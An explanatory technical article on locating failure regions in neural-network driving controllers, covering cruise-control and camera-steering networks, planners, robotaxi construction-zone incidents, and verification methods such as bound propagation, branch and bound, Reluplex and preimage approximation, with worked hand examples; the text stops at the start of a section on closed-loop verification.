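# Finding failure regions in neural-network driving controllers with formal verification and interpretability

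## What is a neural driving controller, and what is a failure region?

A driving controller is the part of an automated driving system that turns measurements or images into steering, braking or a planned path. In many current systems it is a neural network, a large formula whose constants a computer has adjusted to fit examples of driving. Such a network can drive well on every test and still fail on some set of inputs that nobody tried. Formal verification and interpretability both look for such sets by analysing the network itself. Formal verification computes guarantees that hold for whole sets of inputs, and interpretability studies what the numbers inside the network represent. What either can find depends a good deal on the kind of controller, and the kinds differ in size by a factor of about a million.

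### From a few measurements to a camera image

The smallest controllers take only a few measured quantities as input. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, used as a benchmark in a yearly comparison of verification tools. Its five inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed of the two cars. Its one output is an acceleration command, updated every tenth of a second. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and fewer than 2,000 adjustable parameters.

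A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and another constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which gives zero for a negative sum and leaves any other sum unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Suppose a ReLU neuron with invented weights computes the sum 3 × closing speed − 0.2 × gap + 1. At a closing speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 40 m, the sum is 15 − 8 + 1 = 8, so the activation is 8. At 2 m/s and the same gap, the sum is −1, so the activation is 0.

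A layer is a row of neurons that take the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. Because of the ReLU, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the network computes a different linear formula for each pattern of on and off neurons instead of a single linear formula for all inputs. A network of 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, though far fewer ever occur. Training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any particular neuron.

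A camera-to-steering network takes pixels as input instead of measured quantities. The best-known one, now historical, is PilotNet, built by a team at the chip maker NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the network takes the image from one front camera and outputs the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road and changes sign between left and right bends. PilotNet has nine layers and about 250,000 weights. Five of the layers are convolutional, meaning that the same small grids of weights slide across the whole image, and this reuse produces about 27 million connections. The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

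### Planners and vision-language-action models

PilotNet is an early end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a driving command. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the term to systems that output a plan, as long as all their parts can be trained together. Most recent models output a plan, a path for the next few seconds, and leave the steering wheel and pedals to a conventional controller.

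One common design picks the path from a list of candidates. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), an image encoder turns the camera pictures into activations, another part encodes the candidate paths, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) combines the two. Small output networks called scoring heads then estimate how each path would do on driving rules. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) uses a list of 16,384 paths during training and 8,192 in use. Its image input is 512 by 2,048 pixels, which is over three million numbers when colour is included, and its largest image encoder has roughly 300 million weights. The planner in *PlanWAM* (2026) generates 64 candidates for each scene, each with eight positions and headings, and scores them separately on collisions, staying on the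 drivable area, time to collision, progress, driving direction and comfort. The candidate with the best combined score becomes the plan. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, a slight change in the image can switch the plan from one path to the other.

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, the car's speed and perhaps a written instruction or route command, and outputs a path or driving action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists "action tokens" among the possible outputs. These are entries in a fixed vocabulary that stand for movements, as other entries stand for words. The models are usually built from a pretrained language model and have billions of weights.

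### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test runs a controller on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with what a human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car and so change the next input, which means errors accumulate. A slightly wrong steering command puts the car slightly off centre. Human drivers rarely produced images from that position, so the network's next steering command may be worse. Guan and colleagues attribute off-route driving and collisions to this process.

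In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues trained their network to recover from drift by adding shifted and rotated images to the training data, each with a steering label that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. Before any road test, they also simulated closed-loop driving by warping each frame of a recorded video to match where the network's steering would have put the car. They counted a drift of more than a metre from the lane centre as a human intervention.

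Open-loop scores can mislead badly. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) cites simple networks with no sensor input that outscored leading planners on a benchmark measuring only the distance from the human driver's path. The same distinction applies to verification, which can prove properties of a network's output alone or of the motion of the car under its control.

### The failure region

To say that a controller fails, someone must first fix which inputs count and which outputs are acceptable. Write *f* for the network, *X* for the set of inputs under consideration, and *φ* for the specification, a statement about an input and its output that is either true or false. The failure region is

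*F* = { *x* ∈ *X* : *φ*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is false }.

Training produces only *f*. People choose *X* and *φ*, and a different choice gives a different region for the same network. Ideally *X* covers the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Domains can differ in ways that look minor. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small steering networks on two simulated roads that they treated as separate domains, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter bends. Networks trained with fog kept their lane in fog on both roads, but the verification method could certify only the highway network.

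The form of the failure region *F* depends on what *x* is. If *x* is a single image, *F* is a set of images. For example, *X* might contain every moderately foggier version of a given image, and *φ* might require the steering output to stay within a tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues calculate their tolerance from the lane width. A 2.164 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane has 0.668 m on either side, and a steering error is too large if it lasts long enough to use up that room.

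In the cruise-control benchmark, *x* is a starting state. The lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s and then brakes, while the controlled car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. For five seconds, the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4*v* metres, where *v* is the controlled car's speed, so at 30 m/s the limit is 52 m. The controller issues ten commands per second, so *f*(*x*) covers 50 passes through the network, with the equations of motion in between, and *φ* applies to the entire drive. *F* contains every starting state from which the gap falls below the limit at any point in the five seconds.

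The failure region that matters most to people on the road is a set of whole traffic scenes, which is much harder to define. A scene includes the road layout, the other road users and what they do next, the light, the signs and the cones. The network receives only the images that the scene produces, so the output to judge is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the whole process that turns the scene *x* into pixel values. Nobody has an exact formula for *g* or a complete description of *X*. *φ* is also hard to specify, because a computer can't check a rule such as "do not enter a closed work zone" until someone defines "closed" in terms it can evaluate.

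A counterexample is a single member of *F*, and one is enough to disprove a claim that the controller always meets its specification. If the output varies continuously and violates the limit by a clear margin, inputs close enough to the counterexample also fail, so it usually lies inside a region of failures. But the counterexample alone doesn't show how large that region is or how often cars will enter it. An engineer who retrains the network on that one input may shift the region's boundary slightly and leave most of *F* in place.

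### Why passing tests does not rule a region out

Testing can check only finitely many points of *X*, but *X* is usually a continuum. In the cruise-control benchmark, a grid of 100 values for each of the four starting quantities would take 100 million simulated drives and still leave the points between grid values untested. For an input of three million pixel values, a grid is infeasible.

A controller can also fail between two conditions in which its error looks acceptable. Ghalan and colleagues blended images of the arterial road in clear light with images of it under a low sun, and measured the average steering error of a network trained only on clear conditions. The error was 0.37 times the tolerance with the low sun at full strength, but 1.87 times the tolerance at 60% strength. The network would have passed a check of only the two end conditions, yet in closed-loop simulation it left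 its lane on every lap under low sun.

Good average scores also hide failures. The planner DiffusionDrive averages 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates planned paths on recorded traffic scenes. But Sural and Rajkumar found that it scores zero on 653 of the 12,146 scenes, about 5%, because the path hits something, leaves the drivable area or goes the wrong way. Their modified planner reduced the number to 340. They could find these failures because the benchmark happened to include those scenes.

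Random testing can support a claim about how often a controller fails. If 1,000 scenes drawn at random from ordinary driving all pass, the failure rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000. Fatal accidents are so rare that the same reasoning requires enormous test distances. Ghalan and colleagues cite a 2016 calculation by Wachenfeld and Winner, which starts from one fatal accident per 662 million km on German motorways and concludes that showing an improvement would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. A car no safer than present traffic would have about ten fatal accidents over that distance. Five or fewer would be evidence, at roughly the 5% significance level, that the car is safer, and a car twice as safe as present traffic would have about an even chance of that result. A test that allowed no fatal accidents could be shorter, about 2 billion km, but only a car more than four times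 as safe would have an even chance of passing it. Testers may have to start again if the software changes.

These numbers cover only fatalities and depend on the chosen accident rate and significance level. Even so, they make it hard to believe that road testing alone could establish safety before release. Safety standards do not easily solve this problem, because they largely rely on engineers listing in advance how a component can fail.

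### Robotaxis in construction zones

In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars to fix their software after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

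After the recall, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) links the restriction to recent Bay Area incidents with construction zones and highway traffic control. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". A video had also circulated of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States.

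The 13 cases belong to a failure region whose extent nobody outside the company knows. The trigger may be a certain arrangement of cones, a closure missing from the map, or something else. Public reports attribute the fault to software, which could mean a network that detects objects, a network that plans, or the ordinary code around them. The reports do not establish whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones.

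More testing would find more instances of this kind. Verification could in principle cover the whole set, either proving that *F* is empty or finding a member of it. Its main technique, bound propagation, passes a set of inputs through the layers to compute a range that the output cannot leave. But someone must first define *X* and *φ*, and nobody has done so for construction zones.

Interpretability can start without such a description, and it produces hypotheses about causes, for example that a planner's activations barely change when cones close a lane. Current work often uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, but researchers were already examining activations in PilotNet. Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activations of its first two layers and found the outline of the road when the input was an unpaved track, and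 mostly noise when it was a forest. They took this as evidence that the network had learned to detect roads from steering data alone. It is decent evidence for that, but it doesn't show whether the steering output depends on those activations. Checking this would require altering the activations and seeing if the steering changes.

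## How does a verifier find or rule out a failure?

A verifier is a program that takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a specification *φ*, and tries to determine whether the failure region *F* is empty. Most verifiers use bound propagation, which starts from a description of *X*, such as a lower and an upper limit for each input, and computes a range that contains every possible output. If every value in that range is acceptable, *F* is empty. If some values are not, *F* may still be empty, because the range can include values the network never outputs. Much of the research on verification is about making the range narrower.

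An invented steering network with two neurons is small enough to check every step by hand. Its input *x* is the car's offset to the right of the lane centre, in metres, and *X* is the range from 0.2 to 1. Its output is

*u* = 1 − ReLU(*x* + 1) + 3·ReLU(*x* − 0.6),

where a negative *u* steers left and a positive *u* steers right. A car that is already right of centre should not steer further right, so the specification is *u* ≤ 0. Suppose an engineer tests the offsets 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The outputs are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.2, and all four tests pass.

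### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic bounds *u* with the least computation. It replaces every number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. The first neuron's sum, *x* + 1, lies in [1.2, 2], which the ReLU does not change because the whole range is positive. The second neuron's sum, *x* − 0.6, lies in [−0.4, 0.4], and the ReLU turns this into [0, 0.4]. The upper limit on *u* combines the smallest value of the subtracted term with the largest value of the added term, which gives 1 − 1.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 1. The lower limit uses the opposite values and gives 1 − 2 + 3 × 0 = −1, so *u* lies in [−1, 1].

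The true range is [−0.6, 0.2]. The upper limit of 1 is much too high because it combines the first neuron's value at *x* = 0.2 with the second neuron's value at *x* = 1, and a car can't be at both positions at once. Each further layer can widen the interval in the same way, so the final interval for a deep network is often too wide to prove anything. But the calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice, and the interval always contains every output the network can produce.

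### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each bound depends on *x*. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of by constants. A neuron whose sum is positive for every input in *X* is simply on, one whose sum is never positive is off, and both obey an exact linear formula. Only a neuron whose sum can have either sign needs an approximation. Verification papers call such a neuron unstable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, give the usual formula. If the sum *z* runs from a negative limit *l* to a positive limit *h*, then

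α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *h*(*z* − *l*)/(*h* − *l*)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the bent ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through its corner.

In the steering network, the first neuron is always on, so ReLU(*x* + 1) is exactly *x* + 1. The second is unstable, with *l* = −0.4 and *h* = 0.4, and the upper line becomes ReLU(*x* − 0.6) ≤ 0.5(*x* − 0.2). Substituting both into the formula for *u* gives

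*u* ≤ 1 − (*x* + 1) + 3 × 0.5(*x* − 0.2) = 0.5*x* − 0.3.

This is largest at *x* = 1, where it equals 0.2. The bound drops from 1 to 0.2 because the *x* terms from the two neurons partly cancel before the program plugs in any numbers. In a deep network, the program starts at the output and substitutes such lines backwards, one layer at a time, until only the inputs are left. The sign of each weight determines whether the program uses the upper or the lower line.

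The lower bound on *u* depends on the free slope α. With α = 0, the lower line gives *u* ≥ −*x*, so *u* is at least −1. With α = 1, it gives *u* ≥ 2*x* − 1.8, which yields a looser bound of −1.4. With α = 1/3, the *x* terms cancel and *u* ≥ −0.6, which is the true minimum. CROWN's successor, α-CROWN, chooses the slopes of all the unstable neurons automatically by gradient ascent, in small steps that each improve the final bound.

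### Safe, counterexample or unknown

The bound *u* ≤ 0.2 does not show whether *u* ≤ 0 always holds, because a bound can be higher than any output the network produces. An obvious next step is to run the network at the input where the bound is largest. At *x* = 1 the output is 0.2, so a car one metre right of centre steers further right, which is a counterexample to *u* ≤ 0.

Many tools look for counterexamples, a step called falsification, before they attempt a proof. A common search starts from some input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the output worse. From *x* = 0.8, where *u* rises as *x* rises, the search moves up to *x* = 1 and finds the failure. From *x* = 0.4, where *u* rises as *x* falls, it moves down to 0.2 and stops at *u* = −0.2, missing the failure. A search that finds no counterexample therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

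A verifier can return three answers. "Safe" means it has proved that no input in *X* violates the specification. "Counterexample" means it has found an input that does, which it returns. "Unknown" means the bounds were too loose or the time ran out. Tools often print "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for safe and "sat" (satisfiable) for a counterexample, because they phrase the problem as a search for a violating input.

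A verifier is sound if it never calls a set safe when the set contains a failure. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "safe" or "counterexample", though this may take longer than anyone will wait. Interval arithmetic and CROWN are sound but incomplete when used alone. A program that ran the four tests above and declared *X* safe would be unsound. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list several tools that are both sound and complete for ReLU networks, including PyRAT from the French research institute CEA. The competition treats an error as much worse than an "unknown". A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

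Rounding complicates soundness, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the steering network, *u* is exactly 0 at *x* = 0.9. At *x* = 0.89998 it is −0.00004, which is not a failure, but a checker that allows errors of up to 0.0001 would accept this input as a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that under the tolerances of earlier years, the organisers could in principle have marked two contradictory answers as correct. For 2026 they required the input to lie in *X* exactly and recomputed each output in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that worked only within the tolerance still earned full points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. The recomputed output is also rounded, as the organisers acknowledge, so the program in a car can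 still behave slightly differently from the ideal network covered by the proof.

### Branch and bound

Bounds usually get tighter when the input set gets smaller. Branch and bound uses this by splitting *X* into two pieces, bounding the output on each, and splitting again any piece where the result is still inconclusive.

A verifier can split the steering example's input range *X* at 0.6. On the left piece, from 0.2 to 0.6, the second neuron is off, so *u* = −*x* and lies between −0.6 and −0.2. Even interval arithmetic can prove this piece safe. On the right piece, from 0.6 to 1, both neurons are on and *u* is exactly 2*x* − 1.8, which crosses zero at *x* = 0.9. The failure region is therefore every offset above 0.9, up to 1, which is an eighth of *X*. All four tests missed it because the highest was at 0.8.

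The cut at 0.6 happens to be both the midpoint of *X* and the point where the second neuron switches on. In larger networks, input splitting and ReLU splitting are separate methods. Input splitting halves the range of one input. ReLU splitting picks an unstable neuron and treats "on" and "off" as two subproblems. In each subproblem, an exact formula replaces the two approximate lines for that neuron. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes ReLU splitting as the standard scheme.

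Input splitting tends to work better than ReLU splitting when there are few inputs, since one cut can settle whether several neurons are active. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on a four-input controller that balances a pole on a cart. To describe at least three quarters of the inputs that lead to a given action, they needed 3 pieces with input splitting and 106 with ReLU splitting. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, ReLU splitting tends to work better because there are too many input dimensions to cut.

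After a ReLU split, the bounds can be too loose if the program ignores which inputs belong to the subproblem. The subproblem "second neuron on" covers only offsets of 0.6 or more. A program that only substitutes the exact formula *u* = 2*x* − 1.8 still evaluates it over the whole of *X*, and gets a lower bound of −1.4 from *x* = 0.2, which is outside the subproblem. With a single input variable, the program could just shorten the range, but in a deep network, the inputs that turn on a neuron in, say, the fifth layer rarely form a simple range.

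β-CROWN solves this by writing the condition into the bound. Since *x* − 0.6 is never negative in this subproblem, subtracting a positive multiple of it can only make the formula smaller:

*u* ≥ 2*x* − 1.8 − β(*x* − 0.6) for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 2, the *x* terms cancel and *u* ≥ −0.6, where −0.6 is the true minimum of *u*. The program tunes β the same way it tunes α.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and processes many subproblems at once on graphics processors. It came first in the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Its extensions GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add inequalities that shrink the gap between the approximate problem and the true one, and GenBaB extends splitting to functions other than the ReLU.

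The 2025 version also added Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of a piece where the bounds already rule out a failure. In the steering example, the bound *u* ≤ 0.5*x* − 0.3 can exceed zero only if *x* is above 0.6, so the verifier can discard everything up to 0.6 without splitting the piece. Recomputing the bound on what remains gives 2*x* − 1.8, so it can discard everything up to 0.9 too. According to Kaulen and colleagues, clipping reduced the problem size and total running time by more than half on one family of hard problems, the verification of networks that certify a system's stability.

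### Exact solving with Reluplex

An older approach is to write the network and the negated specification as a system of equations and inequalities and check whether it has a solution. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced the best-known solver of this type. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, to handle constraints of the form *r* = max(0, *s*), where *s* is a neuron's sum and *r* its activation.

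For the steering network, the first neuron is always on, so the only difficulty is the second neuron, where *s* = *x* − 0.6. The solver looks for an *x* in *X* with −*x* + 3*r* > 0. At first it allows inconsistent values of *r* and *s*. For example, it might try *x* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.4, which satisfies every linear condition and gives *u* = 1. But *s* is then −0.4, so *r* should be 0. The solver corrects *r*, finds that *u* is no longer positive, adjusts another variable, and so on.

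If such repairs neither find a solution nor rule one out, the solver splits the neuron into its two cases. With the neuron off, *r* is 0 and the condition becomes −*x* > 0, which is impossible because *x* is at least 0.2. With the neuron on, the condition becomes 2*x* − 1.8 > 0, and *x* = 1 is a solution. If both cases had been impossible, the solver would have proved safety. The method is complete because each case is an exact linear problem and the number of cases is finite.

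Splitting every neuron in advance would produce up to 2ⁿ cases for *n* neurons. Reluplex splits a neuron only when the repairs do not suffice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the approach to convolutional networks, notes that many splits turn out to be unnecessary. The original test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. *Reluplex* reports that these were ten times larger than any network earlier methods could analyse.

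Exact solving and bound propagation have since largely merged. On one benchmark in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, computed linear bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. When NeuralSAT's bounds show that a combination of neuron states cannot contain a failure, it records a rule so that it never explores that combination again. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to an optimiser that represents each unstable neuron by a variable that is either 0 or 1.

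### How much of the input set fails

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, which leaves the size of the failure region unknown. One way to measure it is to divide *X* into boxes, each defined by a lower and an upper limit for every input. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) runs an ordinary verifier twice on each box. The first run looks for an input that violates the specification, and if there is none, the box is safe. The second run looks for an input that meets the specification, and if there is none, the whole box fails. If the verifier finds both, the program halves the box and repeats. The violation rate is the total size of the failing boxes divided by the size of *X*.

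In the steering example, cuts at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 are enough, and the violation rate is 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%. Halving happens to land exactly on the boundary at 0.9. If the boundary were at 0.91, one undecided box would always remain around it, half as long after each cut, and the program would have to stop at some chosen precision. With two inputs the boundary is a curve, which takes many small boxes to cover, and with five inputs it takes far more.

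On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. For networks with five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

For larger cases, the same paper introduces an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples some failing inputs, cuts *X* so that about half of them lie on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remainder is small enough to count exactly. It then doubles the count once for every cut. In the steering example, the failing inputs run from 0.9 to 1, so the first cut would be near 0.95. Each side then contains about 0.05 of failing length, and doubling this gives 0.1.

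An uneven cut makes a single estimate wrong, but the program picks each side with probability one half, so the estimates are right on average. To get a reliable lower bound, the program shrinks each estimate slightly, by a factor of 2^(−β), and keeps the smallest of *t* repetitions. (This β is unrelated to the one in β-CROWN.) The result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β*t*), which is below 1% for β = 0.02 and *t* = 350. Running the same method on the acceptable inputs gives an upper bound.

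CountingProVe needed about two hours for five inputs and five hours for ten. It was also tested on an ACAS Xu rule under which the network must not rate "clear of conflict" highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The rule fails on 34 of the 45 networks. For one of them, CountingProVe took four hours to compute a range of 2.35% to 5.22% for the violation rate.

Random testing can give a similarly precise estimate with less computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, about 12,000 random inputs give an interval roughly as narrow at the same 99% confidence, and a network of this size can process them in seconds. The formal method could still be worth the extra computation when failures are so rare that random inputs miss them.

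A violation rate also weights all inputs in *X* equally, though they are seldom equally likely. Suppose the car's offset follows a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. The failure region still covers 12.5% of *X*, but the offset falls in it only about 0.13% of the time.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a distribution into the box method. The program sorts boxes into safe, unsafe and unknown, and always works next on the unknown box with the highest probability. It samples inputs near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, fits a decision tree to them to choose the cuts, and checks each new box with CROWN. The safe boxes' total probability is a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and one minus the unsafe boxes' total is an upper limit.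 The program stops when the unknown boxes' total probability falls below a chosen value. These limits are proved, whereas CountingProVe's hold with 99% confidence. In tests on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, the method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

### The complete set of counterexamples

The Neural Network Verification tool from Vanderbilt University can compute the failure region exactly for ReLU networks. *NNV* (2020) describes how the tool passes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer, representing the set at each layer as a star. A star is the set of points formed by adding combinations of direction vectors to a centre point, with linear limits on the coefficients.

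For the steering network, write the input as *x* = 0.6 + 0.4*a*, with *a* between −1 and 1. The two neurons' sums are then 1.6 + 0.4*a* and 0.4*a*. The second changes sign at *a* = 0, so the ReLU layer divides the star into two:

- For *a* between −1 and 0, the second neuron is off and *u* = −0.6 − 0.4*a*, which is at most −0.2.
- For *a* between 0 and 1, it is on and *u* = −0.6 + 0.8*a*, which is positive when *a* is above 0.75.

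Since *a* describes both the input and the output, translating the failures back to inputs is easy. An *a* above 0.75 means an *x* above 0.9, which is the whole failure region.

Each unstable neuron can split every star in two, potentially doubling the number of stars. For larger networks, the tool offers an approximate analysis that keeps a single, slightly too large star per layer. This analysis can prove safety but does not give the exact set of failures. The exact analysis requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the ReLU, while the approximate one also accepts smooth functions. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 competition version first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries approximate analyses of increasing precision, and finally runs the exact analysis.

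### Preimage approximation

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps to those outputs. The failure region *F* is the preimage of the unacceptable outputs. Computing *F* exactly is rarely feasible, but linear bounds can be used to find one region that contains it and another that lies inside it.

The outer enclosure comes from the upper bound. In the steering example, *u* ≤ 0.5*x* − 0.3, so *u* can be positive only where *x* is above 0.6. This proves, without any cut, that all failures lie between 0.6 and 1. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, used this kind of refinement in the 2025 competition to repeatedly shrink an enclosure of the unsafe inputs.

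The inner region comes from the lower bound, but the best slope α is different from before. With α = 1/3 the bound is *u* ≥ −0.6, which is the best possible guarantee about the minimum but doesn't identify any failing inputs. With α = 1 it is *u* ≥ 2*x* − 1.8, which is positive for every *x* above 0.9, so all of those inputs certainly fail. In this small example, they are the only failures. Zhang and colleagues' tool PREMAP therefore tunes the slopes to make the inner region as large as possible, or the outer one as small as possible, and then splits wherever the gap to the true preimage is largest. The result is a list of non-overlapping polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, such as polygons in two dimensions.

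A safety claim relies on the outer enclosure, since everything outside it is proved safe. The inner region is more useful for debugging because every input in it is a real failure.

The authors mostly computed preimages of a chosen action or a correct classification instead of a failure, but the calculation is the same. On a toy parking task with two inputs, an earlier exact method took about 53 minutes on average and returned 13 polytopes. On networks that advise pilots whether to climb or descend, it took 106 minutes and returned 131. It could not handle the larger controllers. These are the inner regions that Zhang and colleagues obtained, using the largest input range they tried for each controller:

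| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Share of true set covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 4 | 95% | 1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4, one fixed | 21 | 15 | 91% | 11 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75% | 31 s |
| Moon lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75% | 76 s |
| Aircraft joining a formation | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75% | 590 s |
| Handwritten digits, every pixel within ±0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |

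The polytopes are proved, but their coverage is estimated from random samples. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds confidence intervals to the estimates. With 2,000 samples, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide. The paper's method, PREMAP2, is also faster than its predecessor, PREMAP, mainly because it chooses better neurons to split. With ReLU splitting on the moon lander, PREMAP had covered 49% of the true set when it reached the ten-minute limit, while PREMAP2 reached its 75% target in 30 seconds. On the formation task, PREMAP2 also reached the time limit in most runs, with about 47% coverage.

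A list of failing regions can be more useful for retraining than a single counterexample. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such a list while training a network that certifies which states of a system are safe. The program draws states from the listed regions, checks each one, and trains on those that violate the certificate's conditions. The regions may be somewhat too large, since that only wastes samples. A missing region is worse, because training would leave its violations in place.

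Other methods are faster but give a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists safe regions with such a guarantee. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses random forests, which are collections of decision trees fitted to sampled inputs, to propose boxes in which the network always seems to give the output of interest. The program then draws new random inputs from each box and rejects the box if any of them gives a different output. If 459 inputs all give the output of interest, there is 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box's volume does too. The remaining 1% could still contain a failure, even in a box that appears safe.

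### Two inputs and thousands of pixels

With two inputs, anyone can draw the failure region on paper. A box is readable without a drawing, for example "offset above 0.9 m at speeds between 20 and 25 m/s", and an engineer can collect training data for those conditions or have the car hand over control in them. The 2025 random-forest method returns boxes partly for this reason. According to the 2025 paper, an earlier method based on a single decision tree could break a region into so many pieces that the list was hard to interpret, and in bad cases it filled the computer's memory.

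The digit network in the table has 784 inputs, one per pixel of a small grey image. Halving the range of every input once would give 4 boxes for a network with two inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for this one. ReLU splitting avoids this growth in the number of boxes, which is why PREMAP could finish with 563 polytopes. But each polytope needs at least nine inequalities, one for every digit that must score lower than the correct one, and each inequality is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. Together, the polytopes have about four million coefficients. A computer can quickly check whether a given image belongs to the set, but a person reading the coefficients would learn almost nothing about what the images in it have in common.

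The percentage of the input set that a region fills is also a poor measure of its importance. Raising the permitted change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the set's volume by roughly 10⁵². Nearly all of that volume consists of images with random speckle on every pixel, which a camera is unlikely to record. A region that fills 1% of the volume might therefore contain all of the images that matter or none of them.

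A partial remedy is to let only a small patch of the image vary. Björklund and colleagues tested this on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, allowing any colours inside a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, which leaves 27 to 108 free inputs. They gave PREMAP2 ten minutes per image to describe 90% of the patch patterns that leave the classification unchanged. It succeeded in 85% of cases on a fully connected network and 70% on a convolutional one. The original PREMAP succeeded in 50% and 36%, and a competing tool that splits only inputs succeeded in 29% and 13%.

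The next step was to move a patch across the whole image and record, for each position, what share of all possible patterns would change the classification. This reduces an unreadable set to a map of the sensitive places on the sign. On a speed-limit sign, the area near the digit 5 stood out slightly, which makes sense because other speed-limit signs differ only in the first digit. A further test used images with a sign in one quarter and unrelated pictures in the other three, and every position that could change the result lay in the quarter with the sign. For about a fifth of those images, no patch at any position changed the classification, so the map was blank.

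## What can be proved once the controller drives a car?

A proof that a network never steers the wrong way in a single step does not establish that the car stays on the road, because small errors that pass every single-step check can add up to a collision. The reverse also happens, since a poor command may do no harm if the next one corrects it. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network and the car's motion together. It starts from a set of states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and repeats three operations at every control step:

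1. Bound the network's output over all the states in the set.
2. Apply the equations of motion to those states and outputs, which gives a set containing every state the car could be in at the next control step.
3. Check that no state in this set, or on the way to it, is unsafe.

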